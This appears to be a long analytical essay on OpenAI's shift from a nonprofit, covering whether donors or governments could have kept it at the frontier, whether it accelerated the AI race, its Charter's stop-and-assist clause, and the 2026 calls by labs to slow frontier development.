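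Four days later, Montana's attorney general and nine others asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, to vet OpenAI's filings carefully. They worried that state pension funds would have to buy OpenAI shares through index funds once the company went public, Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) reported. In their letter, they accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing", according to the West Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*.

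Both letters cite the Journal's reporting, so they add official attention to the allegations but little new evidence, and neither is a finding of wrongdoing. Republicans wrote both, and Comer had supported Musk's work for the federal government the year before. None of this makes the concern unreasonable. OpenAI's audit committee could address much of it by keeping Altman out of any decision about a company he part-owns and having independent directors check the price. The records Comer requested should show whether it did. Even strict recusal has limits, because the staff who negotiate a deal know which companies their chief executive has invested in.

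### Mixed motives

If the founders had both good and selfish reasons for what they did, we cannot say confidently from the record which were stronger. Knowing would not settle whether OpenAI drifted from its mission, because leaders who want to be rich can run an organisation that continues to pursue its purpose, at least while that is also the way to get rich.

The founders' motives are a poor guide to the results of their choices. Even if Brockman cared only about his billion and the talk of dictatorship was a pretext, refusing Musk's terms stopped one man from gaining control of a lab that hoped to build AGI, which was among the dangers OpenAI had been founded to prevent. Brockman and Sutskever probably meant it when they told Musk that working with him gave the mission its best chance of success, but that belief was one of their reasons for nearly accepting a structure that they came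 to think could make him a dictator.

Evidence of motive helps show which of OpenAI's claims need outside support. Brockman's interest in a billion dollars barely weakens the case for taking investors' money in 2019, because outsiders can check the cost of compute. It matters more for the removal of the profit caps in 2025, because the public has to rely largely on OpenAI's leaders, some of whom are shareholders, to say what investors would have accepted.

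Motives also matter where the rules leave room for judgement. OpenAI's directors have such room, and they rely on executives for much of what they know. Executives with billions at stake could tilt a decision towards profit without lying if they find the arguments for growth more persuasive, much as Brockman and Sutskever stopped worrying about control once their equity looked good enough.

The 2017 talks, in which money and the mission conflicted, are mildly encouraging because the two founders recognised how the prospect of wealth was affecting their judgement and told the people concerned. But their shares then existed only on paper, and OpenAI employed fewer than a hundred people. Brockman's stake is now worth about 30 times the sum he wondered about in his journal, and thousands of colleagues and investors would share the cost of a similar change of heart.

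## What could OpenAI have achieved as a pure nonprofit?

People who debate what OpenAI could have achieved as a pure nonprofit usually imagine one of three outcomes. OpenAI might have stayed at the frontier on donated or public money. It might have become a smaller charity that did safety research, released open models and advised governments. Or it might have closed, or lost its best people to Google and faded.

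At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI could have stayed at the frontier as a charity. One of them, Steven Molo, suggested to Altman that philanthropists could have supplied the capital, noting that Stanford University had raised $3 billion, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. OpenAI's defenders usually assume that the lab would have faded as a pure nonprofit. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk once thought much the same, writing in January 2018 that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Critics who say that OpenAI's purpose never required it to build AGI first mostly have a smaller charity in mind.

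Each side tends to refute whichever alternative scenario suits its argument. Even if donors could not have paid for a frontier lab, a nonprofit OpenAI might have survived as a smaller organization. The success of small research charities does not show that one of them could have built GPT-4.

### Staying at the frontier on gifts or public money

Altman told the jury that he and Brockman had raised about $50 million from charitable donors but needed hundreds of millions and later billions. OpenAI puts gifts from donors other than Musk at more than $90 million. Altman answered Molo's point about Stanford by saying, "I do not believe I could get $200 billion into a nonprofit."

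He was surely right, but $200 billion is what the Foundation's shares were worth, not what a lab needs to spend. Stanford's $3 billion would not have covered OpenAI's research and development in either 2024 or 2025, and Stanford, unlike OpenAI, has generations of wealthy alumni. Selling subscriptions would not have closed the gap either, because OpenAI's revenue in those years paid for almost no research.

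Governments have more money than donors, and the usual model for a public AI lab is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. According to CERN, its 25 member states owe it 1.23 billion Swiss francs (roughly $1.5 billion) for 2026, and Germany owes a fifth of that. More than 12,000 people from other institutions were taking part in its work at the end of 2022, according to a CERN brochure (2023). The teams behind its ATLAS and CMS experiments submitted 158 papers in 2025, and the ATLAS team found evidence of a very rare decay of the Higgs boson, according to CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026).

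A nonprofit laboratory with a budget like CERN's could have paid for the compute behind GPT-4, even if it had needed to buy the hardware for about $800 million. It could perhaps have stayed at the frontier until 2023, but would probably have fallen behind in 2024. Unlike an AI lab, CERN can spend decades on one machine and need not outbid anybody for physicists, because no company is trying to build a bigger collider.

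Creating CERN also took a treaty. According to Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, CAIRNE, a network of European AI laboratories, attributes CERN's success partly to the financial stability the treaty provides and partly to the rule that only public money funds it, which protects its decisions from private interests. OpenAI's founders could not have arranged treaty-backed public funding by themselves in 2018.

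On 2 December 2026 seven European countries launched the European Future AI Lab, a nonprofit that will receive public computing time and €800 million of private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion, with work expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that campaigns for a "CERN for AI", estimates that a world-class developer would cost €30–35 billion over three years.

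This is about a thirtieth of what the think tank considers necessary. The private money comes to €160 million a year, in the same range as what the Chinese followers MiniMax and Z.ai each spent on research compute. The lab may do good work on that budget, but it is unlikely to lead.

Public money also comes with national aims. The French president's office announced the project in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026) as a way to advance "sovereign" European AI research. A government-funded OpenAI would have had no shareholders, but it might have found it just as hard to put the interests of all humanity ahead of those of its funders.

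### What a smaller charity can do

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is probably the closest comparison. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, set it up in 2014, a year before OpenAI, and it is still a nonprofit. In March 2026 it had about 200 staff and had released more than 300 models and other research products, with over 33 million downloads, according to GeekWire. It publishes its models' training data, code and evaluation tools as well as their weights, so outsiders can retrace how it made them. OpenAI released its open-weight models of 2025 without their training data.

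Nathan Lambert, who worked on Ai2's OLMo language models and left in 2026, conceded in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that its work was "far from the frontier in performance". He thinks it was still influential because researchers elsewhere could use Ai2's published recipes to study how training works. In a 2024 paper, his team coined "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for rewarding a model when a program can confirm that its answer is correct. Shortly before, OpenAI had released a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning but kept the recipe secret. Lambert is judging his own work, and he adds that fully open recipes for this stage of training are falling further behind.

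EleutherAI built language models with far fewer resources. It began in 2020 as a group of volunteers who wanted an open equivalent of GPT-3. Using donated computing, they released GPT-NeoX in 2022, a model about a ninth of GPT-3's size. They later formed a nonprofit and focused more on understanding models. For example, they published snapshots of a family of models at many stages of training, which allowed studies that outside researchers could not have done on OpenAI's closed models.

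Mila, the Montreal research institute founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is closer to a university department. Its strength is in ideas and training people. In the January 2018 email, which OpenAI published, Brockman listed the field's main breakthroughs of the previous few years. Three came from graduate students, including Ian Goodfellow in Bengio's group, who invented generative adversarial networks (a way of training one network to produce images that another cannot distinguish from real ones). By the time Brockman wrote, all three worked at Google or OpenAI.

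Bengio's newest organisation, LawZero, is the best guide to what a safety charity can raise today. It started in June 2025 with 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, Patriquin (2026) reported that LawZero had roughly 40 staff by July 2026 and hoped to have 100 within a year. In September, Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). If they pay it all, LawZero will have received more from the two governments than OpenAI ever raised in donations, though OpenAI now spends that much on compute in less than two days.

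LawZero is developing what it calls Scientist AI, a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. Such a system could check an AI agent's next action and block it if harm looks too likely. In the summer of 2026, LawZero's researchers published a formal argument that a predictor of this kind could forecast the behaviour of agents without becoming an agent itself. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarises the argument. The researchers still have to show that the approach works in systems as capable as those it would supervise.

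| Organisation | Money | People | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2 | $152 million over five years from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia, plus grants from a $3.1 billion foundation | About 200 in March 2026 | Over 300 models and other releases |
| LawZero | Up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany | About 40 in July 2026 | A formal safety argument for Scientist AI |
| European Future AI Lab | Over €1 billion at first | Due to start work in 2027 | None yet |
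| CERN | CHF 1.23 billion from member states in 2026 | Over 12,000 outside participants in 2022 | 158 papers from two experiments in 2025 |
| OpenAI, for comparison | $19.2 billion spent on research and development in 2025 | Several thousand in 2025 | Frontier models |

### Would the researchers have stayed?

In his January 2018 email to Musk, Brockman wrote, "We lose people on comp currently, but pretty much only on comp." Musk was OpenAI's largest donor, and Brockman was proposing to grow from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. He therefore had a reason to describe the problem as one that money would solve.

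If he was right, this is partly good news for the nonprofit. People were not leaving because they doubted its purpose or found the work dull, and a charity may pay competitive salaries. Some also accepted less pay. Sutskever testified that he had turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He now values his stake in the company at about $7 billion, but he can hardly have counted on that when he joined a charity.

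Still, a hundred researchers at $1 million each would have cost $100 million a year, and OpenAI has received only about $135 million in gifts in total. A charity also can't offer shares, which start-ups use to compete with richer employers. A small, well-paid lab was possible, but only with a donor as generous as Musk had promised to be.

Ai2 has recently had the same problem. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026 to do research at the largest scale. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to consider whether trying to keep up was the best use of philanthropic money. GeekWire found that at least ten people from Ai2 have since joined Microsoft, including the core of the OLMo team. They made up only about a twentieth of the staff, but an AI lab can depend heavily on a few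 people.

Pay was probably only one reason for the departures. Farhadi wanted more compute than Ai2 could provide. The foundation that is now Ai2's main backer had also stopped giving it an overall annual budget and started asking for proposals. People familiar with the matter said this contributed to the departures. Donors, too, can evidently unsettle a lab, even when they support its mission.

But Ai2 kept operating. After the departures, it brought a new computing cluster online, according to GeekWire, and in October 2026 it announced the release of new software for training large open models.

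OpenAI's record also counts against the idea that it was about to fade. It published the first GPT model in June 2018 and announced GPT-2 in February 2019, after Musk stopped his quarterly donations and before it announced the capped-profit company. These models began the line of research that led to ChatGPT. Altman testified that losing Musk's money left OpenAI with very little time before its funds ran out, but other donors contributed, and by December 2018 he expected to have enough for two years.

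None of this shows that the team would have stayed until 2022. In December 2018 Musk said OpenAI had no chance of being relevant to Google "without a dramatic change in execution and resources". OpenAI soon got new resources, so nobody can tell whether he was right.

### Can a lab without frontier models influence anyone?

Less than three months before OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground", and that keeping it meant trying to remain a nonprofit. Governments often mistrusted recommendations from companies, he wrote, so OpenAI should offer them "trusted, unbiased policy advice". On this view, OpenAI would lose some influence by becoming a company, even if better models gave it influence too.

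Bengio's experience since 2023 supports both positions. He has chaired the International AI Safety Report. According to Bengio, its 2026 edition drew on more than 100 experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. He did not need a frontier model to do this, though few people have his standing as a scientist. But in 2023 he was also the lead signatory of an open letter that asked companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months, and the companies continued. The evidence of influence on law is even weaker, because although reports like Bengio's inform legislators, it is hard to show that any particular rule exists because of one.

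A small lab can change safety practice by inventing something that others want to use. In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI from people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. They tested it on video games and simulated robots, which took little compute by today's standards. Developers later adopted the method widely to make chatbots follow instructions. OpenAI was still a pure nonprofit when it helped invent the method, but much of the method's influence came after OpenAI applied it to large language models, and a smaller lab might have had to wait for a company to do that.

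LawZero is in this position now. Its staff plan to start with a guardrail that developers can attach to existing models, and they hope to work with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. If developers aren't interested, LawZero can only publish its results and try to persuade governments to require something similar. A frontier lab can adopt a new safeguard without asking anyone, but only for its own models.

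### What other safety-minded founders chose

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted to put more weight on safety. They set it up as a public benefit corporation rather than a charity and took investors' money. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a study of AI companies' structures for the AI Now Institute, reports that they had raised over $30 billion by September 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of $1.26 billion.

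Sutskever made a similar choice after he left OpenAI in 2024. He and two partners founded Safe Superintelligence, which had ten employees when it raised $1 billion that September, CTech reported. The money was to buy computing power and hire top researchers. In 2025 the company raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, still without a product, according to OODA Loop.

These choices are decent evidence that people who know the field and care about safety do not think donations can pay for frontier research. However, the founders stood to become very rich, and their choices are not independent evidence because they had learned their trade at OpenAI and probably shared its belief in scale.

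Critics also reply that OpenAI had already set the terms of competition. By 2021 it had released GPT-3 and taken $1 billion from Microsoft, so anyone who wanted to work at the frontier had to match a lab with investors. On this view, what Anthropic's founders needed in 2021 is weak evidence of what OpenAI needed in 2019. The argument has some merit, but Google had far more compute than OpenAI before OpenAI had any investors. DeepMind's founders, who also worried about the dangers of AGI, took investors' money and then sold their lab to Google before OpenAI existed.

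Safe Superintelligence poses a different problem for OpenAI's defenders because it raised $3 billion for research without selling anything. A lab can therefore take investors' money without immediately building a consumer business. But the company's backers were betting on Sutskever's reputation, and they had already seen from ChatGPT how valuable a leading lab could become. OpenAI had Sutskever in 2019, but investors had not yet seen a success like ChatGPT.

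Bengio, who had the same freedom in 2025, chose a nonprofit. LawZero said it chose this structure to be "insulated from market and government pressures" (Riehl, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). The choice seems to have depended on what the founders wanted to build. Those who wanted to train the most capable models went to investors, while Bengio started with a tool for supervising other people's models and went to foundations and governments.

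### Which claims can be tested?

The comparisons support the claim that OpenAI could have survived as a charity and done valuable research, though they probably overstate nonprofits' success a little because labs that failed early rarely appear in such comparisons. They don't support the idea that donors would have kept OpenAI at the frontier after about 2023. A public laboratory might have stayed there, but no government is known to have offered OpenAI the money. The argument that OpenAI had to take investors' money or become irrelevant therefore holds only if a lab needs frontier models to be relevant.

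Nobody can test whether a smaller OpenAI would have done more good than the real one. The answer depends partly on whether its rivals would have moved more slowly and where researchers like Sutskever would have gone. The comparisons are also not fully independent, because several of these organisations exist partly in response to OpenAI. EleutherAI's volunteers set out to reproduce GPT-3. Bengio became alarmed about AI in early 2023 while trying out ChatGPT, and the next year he began work on what became LawZero. If OpenAI had stayed small, LawZero might not exist, and governments might have seen less reason to fund an organisation like it.

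## Did OpenAI speed up the race it was founded to restrain?

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Critics say OpenAI then did more than any other lab to start that race. If so, it has damaged its own mission, however good its reasons for taking investors' money.

OpenAI could have sped up the race in three ways. It may have made models of a given ability arrive earlier. It may have attracted money that investors would otherwise have spent later or elsewhere. And it may have pushed competitors to take less care. Assessing each effect means comparing what happened with a world without OpenAI, where many of its researchers would have worked at Google instead.

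There is good evidence that OpenAI drew money into AI and that ChatGPT made Google hurry. OpenAI's effect on AI capabilities is harder to measure. The company probably made some of them arrive months earlier, and perhaps a year or two earlier.

### Earlier capabilities

In January 2020 OpenAI researchers published a paper on what they called scaling laws. They found that a language model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next word of a text, fell smoothly as they increased the model's size, training data and compute. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11%. A lab could therefore estimate how well a much larger model would predict text before paying to train it. That May, OpenAI described GPT-3, which was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 and could pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's request.

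After these two papers, any well-funded lab could see what to build next. Some of the people who knew most about it also left OpenAI, including the papers' lead authors, Jared Kaplan and Tom Brown, who co-founded Anthropic. Later departures led to the founding of Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, where OpenAI co-founder John Schulman is now chief scientist.

But OpenAI was building on other people's ideas. Google researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind every GPT model, in 2017. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu published similar scaling results that December. Google also already knew how to build a chatbot. It announced a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021, 18 months before ChatGPT, but kept it from the public. In April 2022 it described PaLM, a model three times the size of GPT-3.

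Training compute also shows no obvious break when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and a single steady growth rate fits the years before and after. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* puts growth at four to five times a year, and at about four times a year for the very largest models since 2018, though it cannot rule out some acceleration. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth at five times a year for frontier language models since 2020.

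The steady growth in compute is weaker evidence than it seems that OpenAI didn't speed up the race, because companies had to fund that growth. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold each year. At that rate, a frontier training run would cost about 150 times as much after four years. Few companies would have kept paying for this without some sign that customers wanted the result, and ChatGPT was the first convincing sign. Without it, the growth in compute might have slowed.

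AI capabilities did speed up later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI links this roughly to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Since then, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

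OpenAI's responsibility is easier to argue for reasoning models than for ChatGPT. In the essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, dates the first convincing results on these models to mid-2023, more than a year before the release. OpenAI hid the models' written reasoning from users. Pachocki says this was mainly to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring the models, and secondarily to stop competitors from training on it. DeepSeek still released its own reasoning model about four months after OpenAI's.

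The time competitors took to catch up gives a rough idea of how far ahead OpenAI was. DeepMind announced a stronger language model about a year and a half after GPT-3. Google and Anthropic took about a year to match GPT-4. These gaps may understate OpenAI's effect, because competitors had learned from its example what would work. They may also overstate it, because OpenAI's researchers could have made the same discoveries at Google.

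### More money

Investment, unlike training compute, shows a break from its earlier trend. The 2024 AI Index counted $25.2 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2023, nearly eight times as much as in 2022. Private investment in AI as a whole fell slightly that year, so part of the increase was money moving from other kinds of AI to the kind OpenAI had made famous.

Hardware sales point the same way. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Nvidia began selling a much better chip, the H100, around the same time, which would have raised the total even if demand had been steady. But the surge was too large for the H100 alone to explain, and it has lasted. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in February 2026 that capital spending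 by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release.

Another company might have set off the same boom a little later. Google had the models, and Anthropic had built an early version of its chatbot Claude before ChatGPT came out. But both had chosen to wait, and it isn't clear how long they would have waited. OpenAI's defenders can reasonably say that a boom was coming, though it is much harder to deny that OpenAI started this one.

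### Less caution

ChatGPT alarmed Google's managers, who declared a "code red" within weeks. On 6 February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. The next day Microsoft put an OpenAI model into its search engine, Bing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance."

Both launches went badly. Bard made a factual error in its first advertisement, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value. Bing's chatbot threatened some users and told a New York Times journalist that it loved him. Microsoft then limited the length of conversations. The damage was mostly to the companies' reputations, but these are the mistakes one would expect from rushed firms.

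The best-known criticism came from Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board. In October 2023, she, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels wrote a report on costly signals for CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. Costly signals are statements or actions that will hurt the sender if it backs down. They wrote that ChatGPT's success had led competitors to speed up or get around their internal safety and ethics reviews, and that Google had created a "green lane" to release products faster. They found this "strikingly similar" to the race to the bottom that OpenAI said it wanted to avoid, and contrasted it with Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back until another company had released something comparable.

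Altman complained to Toner about the report, and weeks later she and three other directors voted to dismiss him. The quarrel doesn't make the report less reliable, since the press had already covered Google's changes to its reviews. The report's weak point is the assumption that Google had been holding back out of caution. Google also had a commercial reason not to release LaMDA, because it earned most of its money from search advertising, which a good chatbot might undermine.

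There is also evidence that ChatGPT made the field more careful in some respects. In the year after its release, Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks for testing models for catastrophic risks, and Britain held the first international summit on AI safety. Few politicians had shown much interest in the subject before they could try a chatbot themselves.

Competition has since reduced some of that caution. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" of his own after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause scaling its models if its safety measures fell behind. Kaplan said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if other labs carried on. OpenAI described this kind of race in 2018, although the race now has several leaders and OpenAI could not end it alone.

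### Is it safer to build AGI sooner?

OpenAI has long argued that moving early can be the careful choice. In one version of the argument, if a lab releases each model as it becomes ready, society can get used to it, find its faults and write rules before a more dangerous one arrives. Altman repeated this in his 2026 principles, writing that society and technology "co-evolve, and that requires time".

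Yoshua Bengio's change of course after he tried ChatGPT is a good example of the effect OpenAI hoped for. But early release gives society more time only if it brings preparation forward more than it does the danger. If, for example, ChatGPT made governments start preparing three years earlier, but the investment it attracted also brought dangerous systems three years closer, governments would have gained no time. The real numbers are unknown, and OpenAI's defenders usually count only the earlier preparation.

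Another version of the argument concerns hardware. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), Altman wrote that many at the company thought the safest course was for AGI to come soon but develop slowly from there. Chips become cheaper and more plentiful every year. If labs waited a decade, whoever then discovered how to build AGI could immediately run it on an enormous stock of hardware, and its abilities might advance sharply before anyone could react. Researchers call this stock a compute overhang. If labs build AGI while chips are scarce, each step has to wait for more hardware.

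The argument depends on hardware accumulating whether or not AI labs buy it. Epoch AI's figures suggest that most of it would not. Since 2023, AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year. At that rate, a lab that waited five years could train a model with about seven times as much compute for the same money. Over five years at the actual growth rate, labs' training compute rose about 3,000-fold. Nearly all of that increase came from spending more on additional chips and longer training runs.

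A latecomer could decide to spend heavily all at once. But it would first need a data centre and chips, which no one would have stockpiled without earlier orders. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Some of the 49% also exists because AI labs buy so much from chip designers, so a less active industry would probably have accumulated even less.

OpenAI's own purchases fit the argument badly, because a company that feared idle chips would have a reason to use the existing ones but not to pay for many more. In February 2024, a year after Altman's post, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was seeking trillions of dollars to expand the world's chip production. In October 2025 he said OpenAI had committed to about 30 gigawatts of computing capacity and wanted to be able to add a gigawatt, enough to power roughly a million American homes, every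 week.

OpenAI's chips are already in use, so they are not a stockpile, as its defenders usually point out, but the company could still switch them to other work. Final training runs accounted for only an estimated $500 million of OpenAI's $7 billion compute bill in 2024. If its researchers had discovered a far better way to train models, they could in principle have given a single model more than ten times as much compute, though moving chips from customers to training is slow and expensive in practice. The danger increases if AI can do research itself, because OpenAI could then switch hardware from answering customers' questions to running thousands of artificial researchers.

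In the 2026 principles, Altman gives a different reason for the purchases. He concedes that "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" looks weird, but says the aim is to make AI cheap enough for everyone. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* treats this as a justification for business decisions OpenAI had already made. Another reason for speed, according to Pachocki, is that the world will need powerful, aligned AI to defend itself against hackers and rogue systems, though he adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

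OpenAI has kept the same conclusion while its reasons have changed, and it has not explained what became of its worry about overhang. Outsiders should therefore give the hardware argument little weight as a description of why the company moved fast. It is still reasonable to find new arguments as circumstances change, and cheap access and better defences are both worth having.

### The promise to stop competing

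In his 2023 post, Altman also named two protections against a reckless race. One was the cap on investors' returns, which was meant to keep OpenAI from taking catastrophic risks for unlimited profit. OpenAI removed the cap in 2025. The other was the stop-and-assist clause.

The Charter's section on long-term safety commits OpenAI "to stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI would settle the details in "case-by-case agreements", and a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

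This was an unusual promise for a lab to make. In the CSET report's terms, OpenAI was tying its hands, because it would look bad if it broke a public commitment. But OpenAI kept a lot of discretion. It did not define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious", it named nobody else to judge whether a project qualified, and it called the two-year trigger only typical. To act on the promise, OpenAI would also need to know how close a competitor was to AGI, which competitors tend to keep secret.

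Anthropic is the obvious candidate. Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarises an essay arguing that Anthropic already qualifies and that OpenAI should give way to it. The case has some basis. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to put more weight on safety, and both companies now talk as though AI that can do AI research is close. OpenAI aims to have AI do a significant share of its research by March 2028.

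Even so, the conditions have probably not been met. Automating part of a lab's research falls short of outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Anthropic is not clearly ahead either, since in November 2026 Epoch AI rated Anthropic's best model, Claude Fable 5.2, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on its capabilities index. OpenAI could also dispute that Anthropic is safety-conscious enough, because Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. OpenAI has never announced that any project meets the conditions.

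A deeper problem is that the clause applies only if OpenAI is behind, so OpenAI can avoid having to honour it by racing harder. Under its next heading, the Charter even encourages this by saying that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". When several labs are close, each can believe it will reach AGI first, so a promise to help the winner doesn't slow any of them down until it is almost too late to make a difference.

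The 2026 principles leave the clause out and contain a softer sentence about cooperation.

| | Charter, 2018 | Principles, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A safety-conscious rival comes close to AGI first | Serious alignment, safety or societal problems remain unsolved |
| Threshold | Typically a better-than-even chance of success within two years | None |
| What OpenAI would do | Stop competing and help the rival | Work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects before going further |
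| Strength | "We commit" | "We expect there will be periods" |

The new sentence suits the present situation better in one respect, because it applies even if OpenAI isn't losing. Labs that are level with each other could use it to agree on a joint delay. But it is a forecast of what OpenAI will need to do, which is much easier to abandon than a commitment. It also wouldn't require OpenAI to give up its position to anyone.

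### Calls to slow down

In 2026 OpenAI's leaders began to say openly that AI development might have to slow. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic proposed on 4 June that leading companies find a coordinated way to pause, a day after OpenAI had argued for a different approach. Four days later, Altman and Pachocki (2026) called in *Built for broad benefit* for an international organisation that could coordinate the leading labs, "including slowing frontier development when needed".

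The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* noted that this fits awkwardly with the goals in the same post, the first of which is to build an automated AI researcher. Altman and Pachocki answer that alignment is a hard research problem and that people will need AI's help to solve it. They may be right, but the same system would also speed up everything else OpenAI does.

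On 28 July, employees of several labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). A copy of the signatory list captured that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 names or anonymous entries. Of these, 330 were OpenAI employees, including Pachocki and the chief research officer, Mark Chen. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the statement as companies, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

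Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained why the signatories wanted the government involved. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. A lab that slowed down alone would lose customers and staff to its competitors, and those competitors would keep advancing the technology.

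Pachocki went further in a September essay. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. The Next Web noted in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* that the essay appeared three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. On the same day as the essay, OpenAI published another post saying that its researchers now got 3.1 days of machine work for each day of their own.

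Pachocki says OpenAI focuses on self-improving AI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, though he doubts that the field as a whole should greatly speed up the research. His reasoning is coherent, but every lab can make the same argument, and none will slow down if they all do.

OpenAI has made some promises to hold back on its own. Pachocki says it will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, says the company will slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, and that it has done so before. He also wants shared rules on when development should slow, and is willing to start on voluntary ones without the government. Neither man gives a measurable point at which OpenAI would stop, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the company had passed that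 point.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. According to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026), Altman had already told his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down, perhaps alongside other labs. He told Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, that companies needed to put egos and competition aside. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that he backed Amodei's idea of "pacing" that weekend and accepted that it would have a cost.

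Six days after Amodei's essay, four chatbot subscribers sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly endorsing Amodei's proposal, and that slower progress would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite the July statement as an early sign of coordination. They hope to represent subscribers across the country.

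The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement, since executives can support the same idea in public without promising each other anything. The legal worry is still real. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover safety talks. Altman replied that OpenAI did not "need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to begin. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has said there is "no world" in which he would grant AI companies a waiver, and President Trump has rejected the calls for regulation.

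The same law could also block the stop-and-assist clause. In 2018 OpenAI was a charity with nothing to sell, so it could offer to stop competing without affecting any customers. If it now agreed with Anthropic to stop, two of the largest sellers of AI would be deciding together which of them stays in the market. By becoming a business, OpenAI made its most demanding promise harder to keep, and possibly unlawful in its original form.

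OpenAI has continued to look for a political solution. On 21 September it called for a US-led international coalition on AI safety (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). Two days later Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable and asked for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November that OpenAI's spending on compute has been growing about threefold a year. Much of that spending follows from contracts OpenAI signed before September, so it is too early to treat the figure as proof that the speeches were empty.

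The plaintiffs say they don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down for safety. OpenAI is therefore free to do what Pachocki and Lehane have promised, though it would lose ground to its competitors. It could make the promise more believable by publishing in advance which test results would require it to stop, and by letting someone outside the company check the results.

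## What did the nonprofit keep and give up in 2025?

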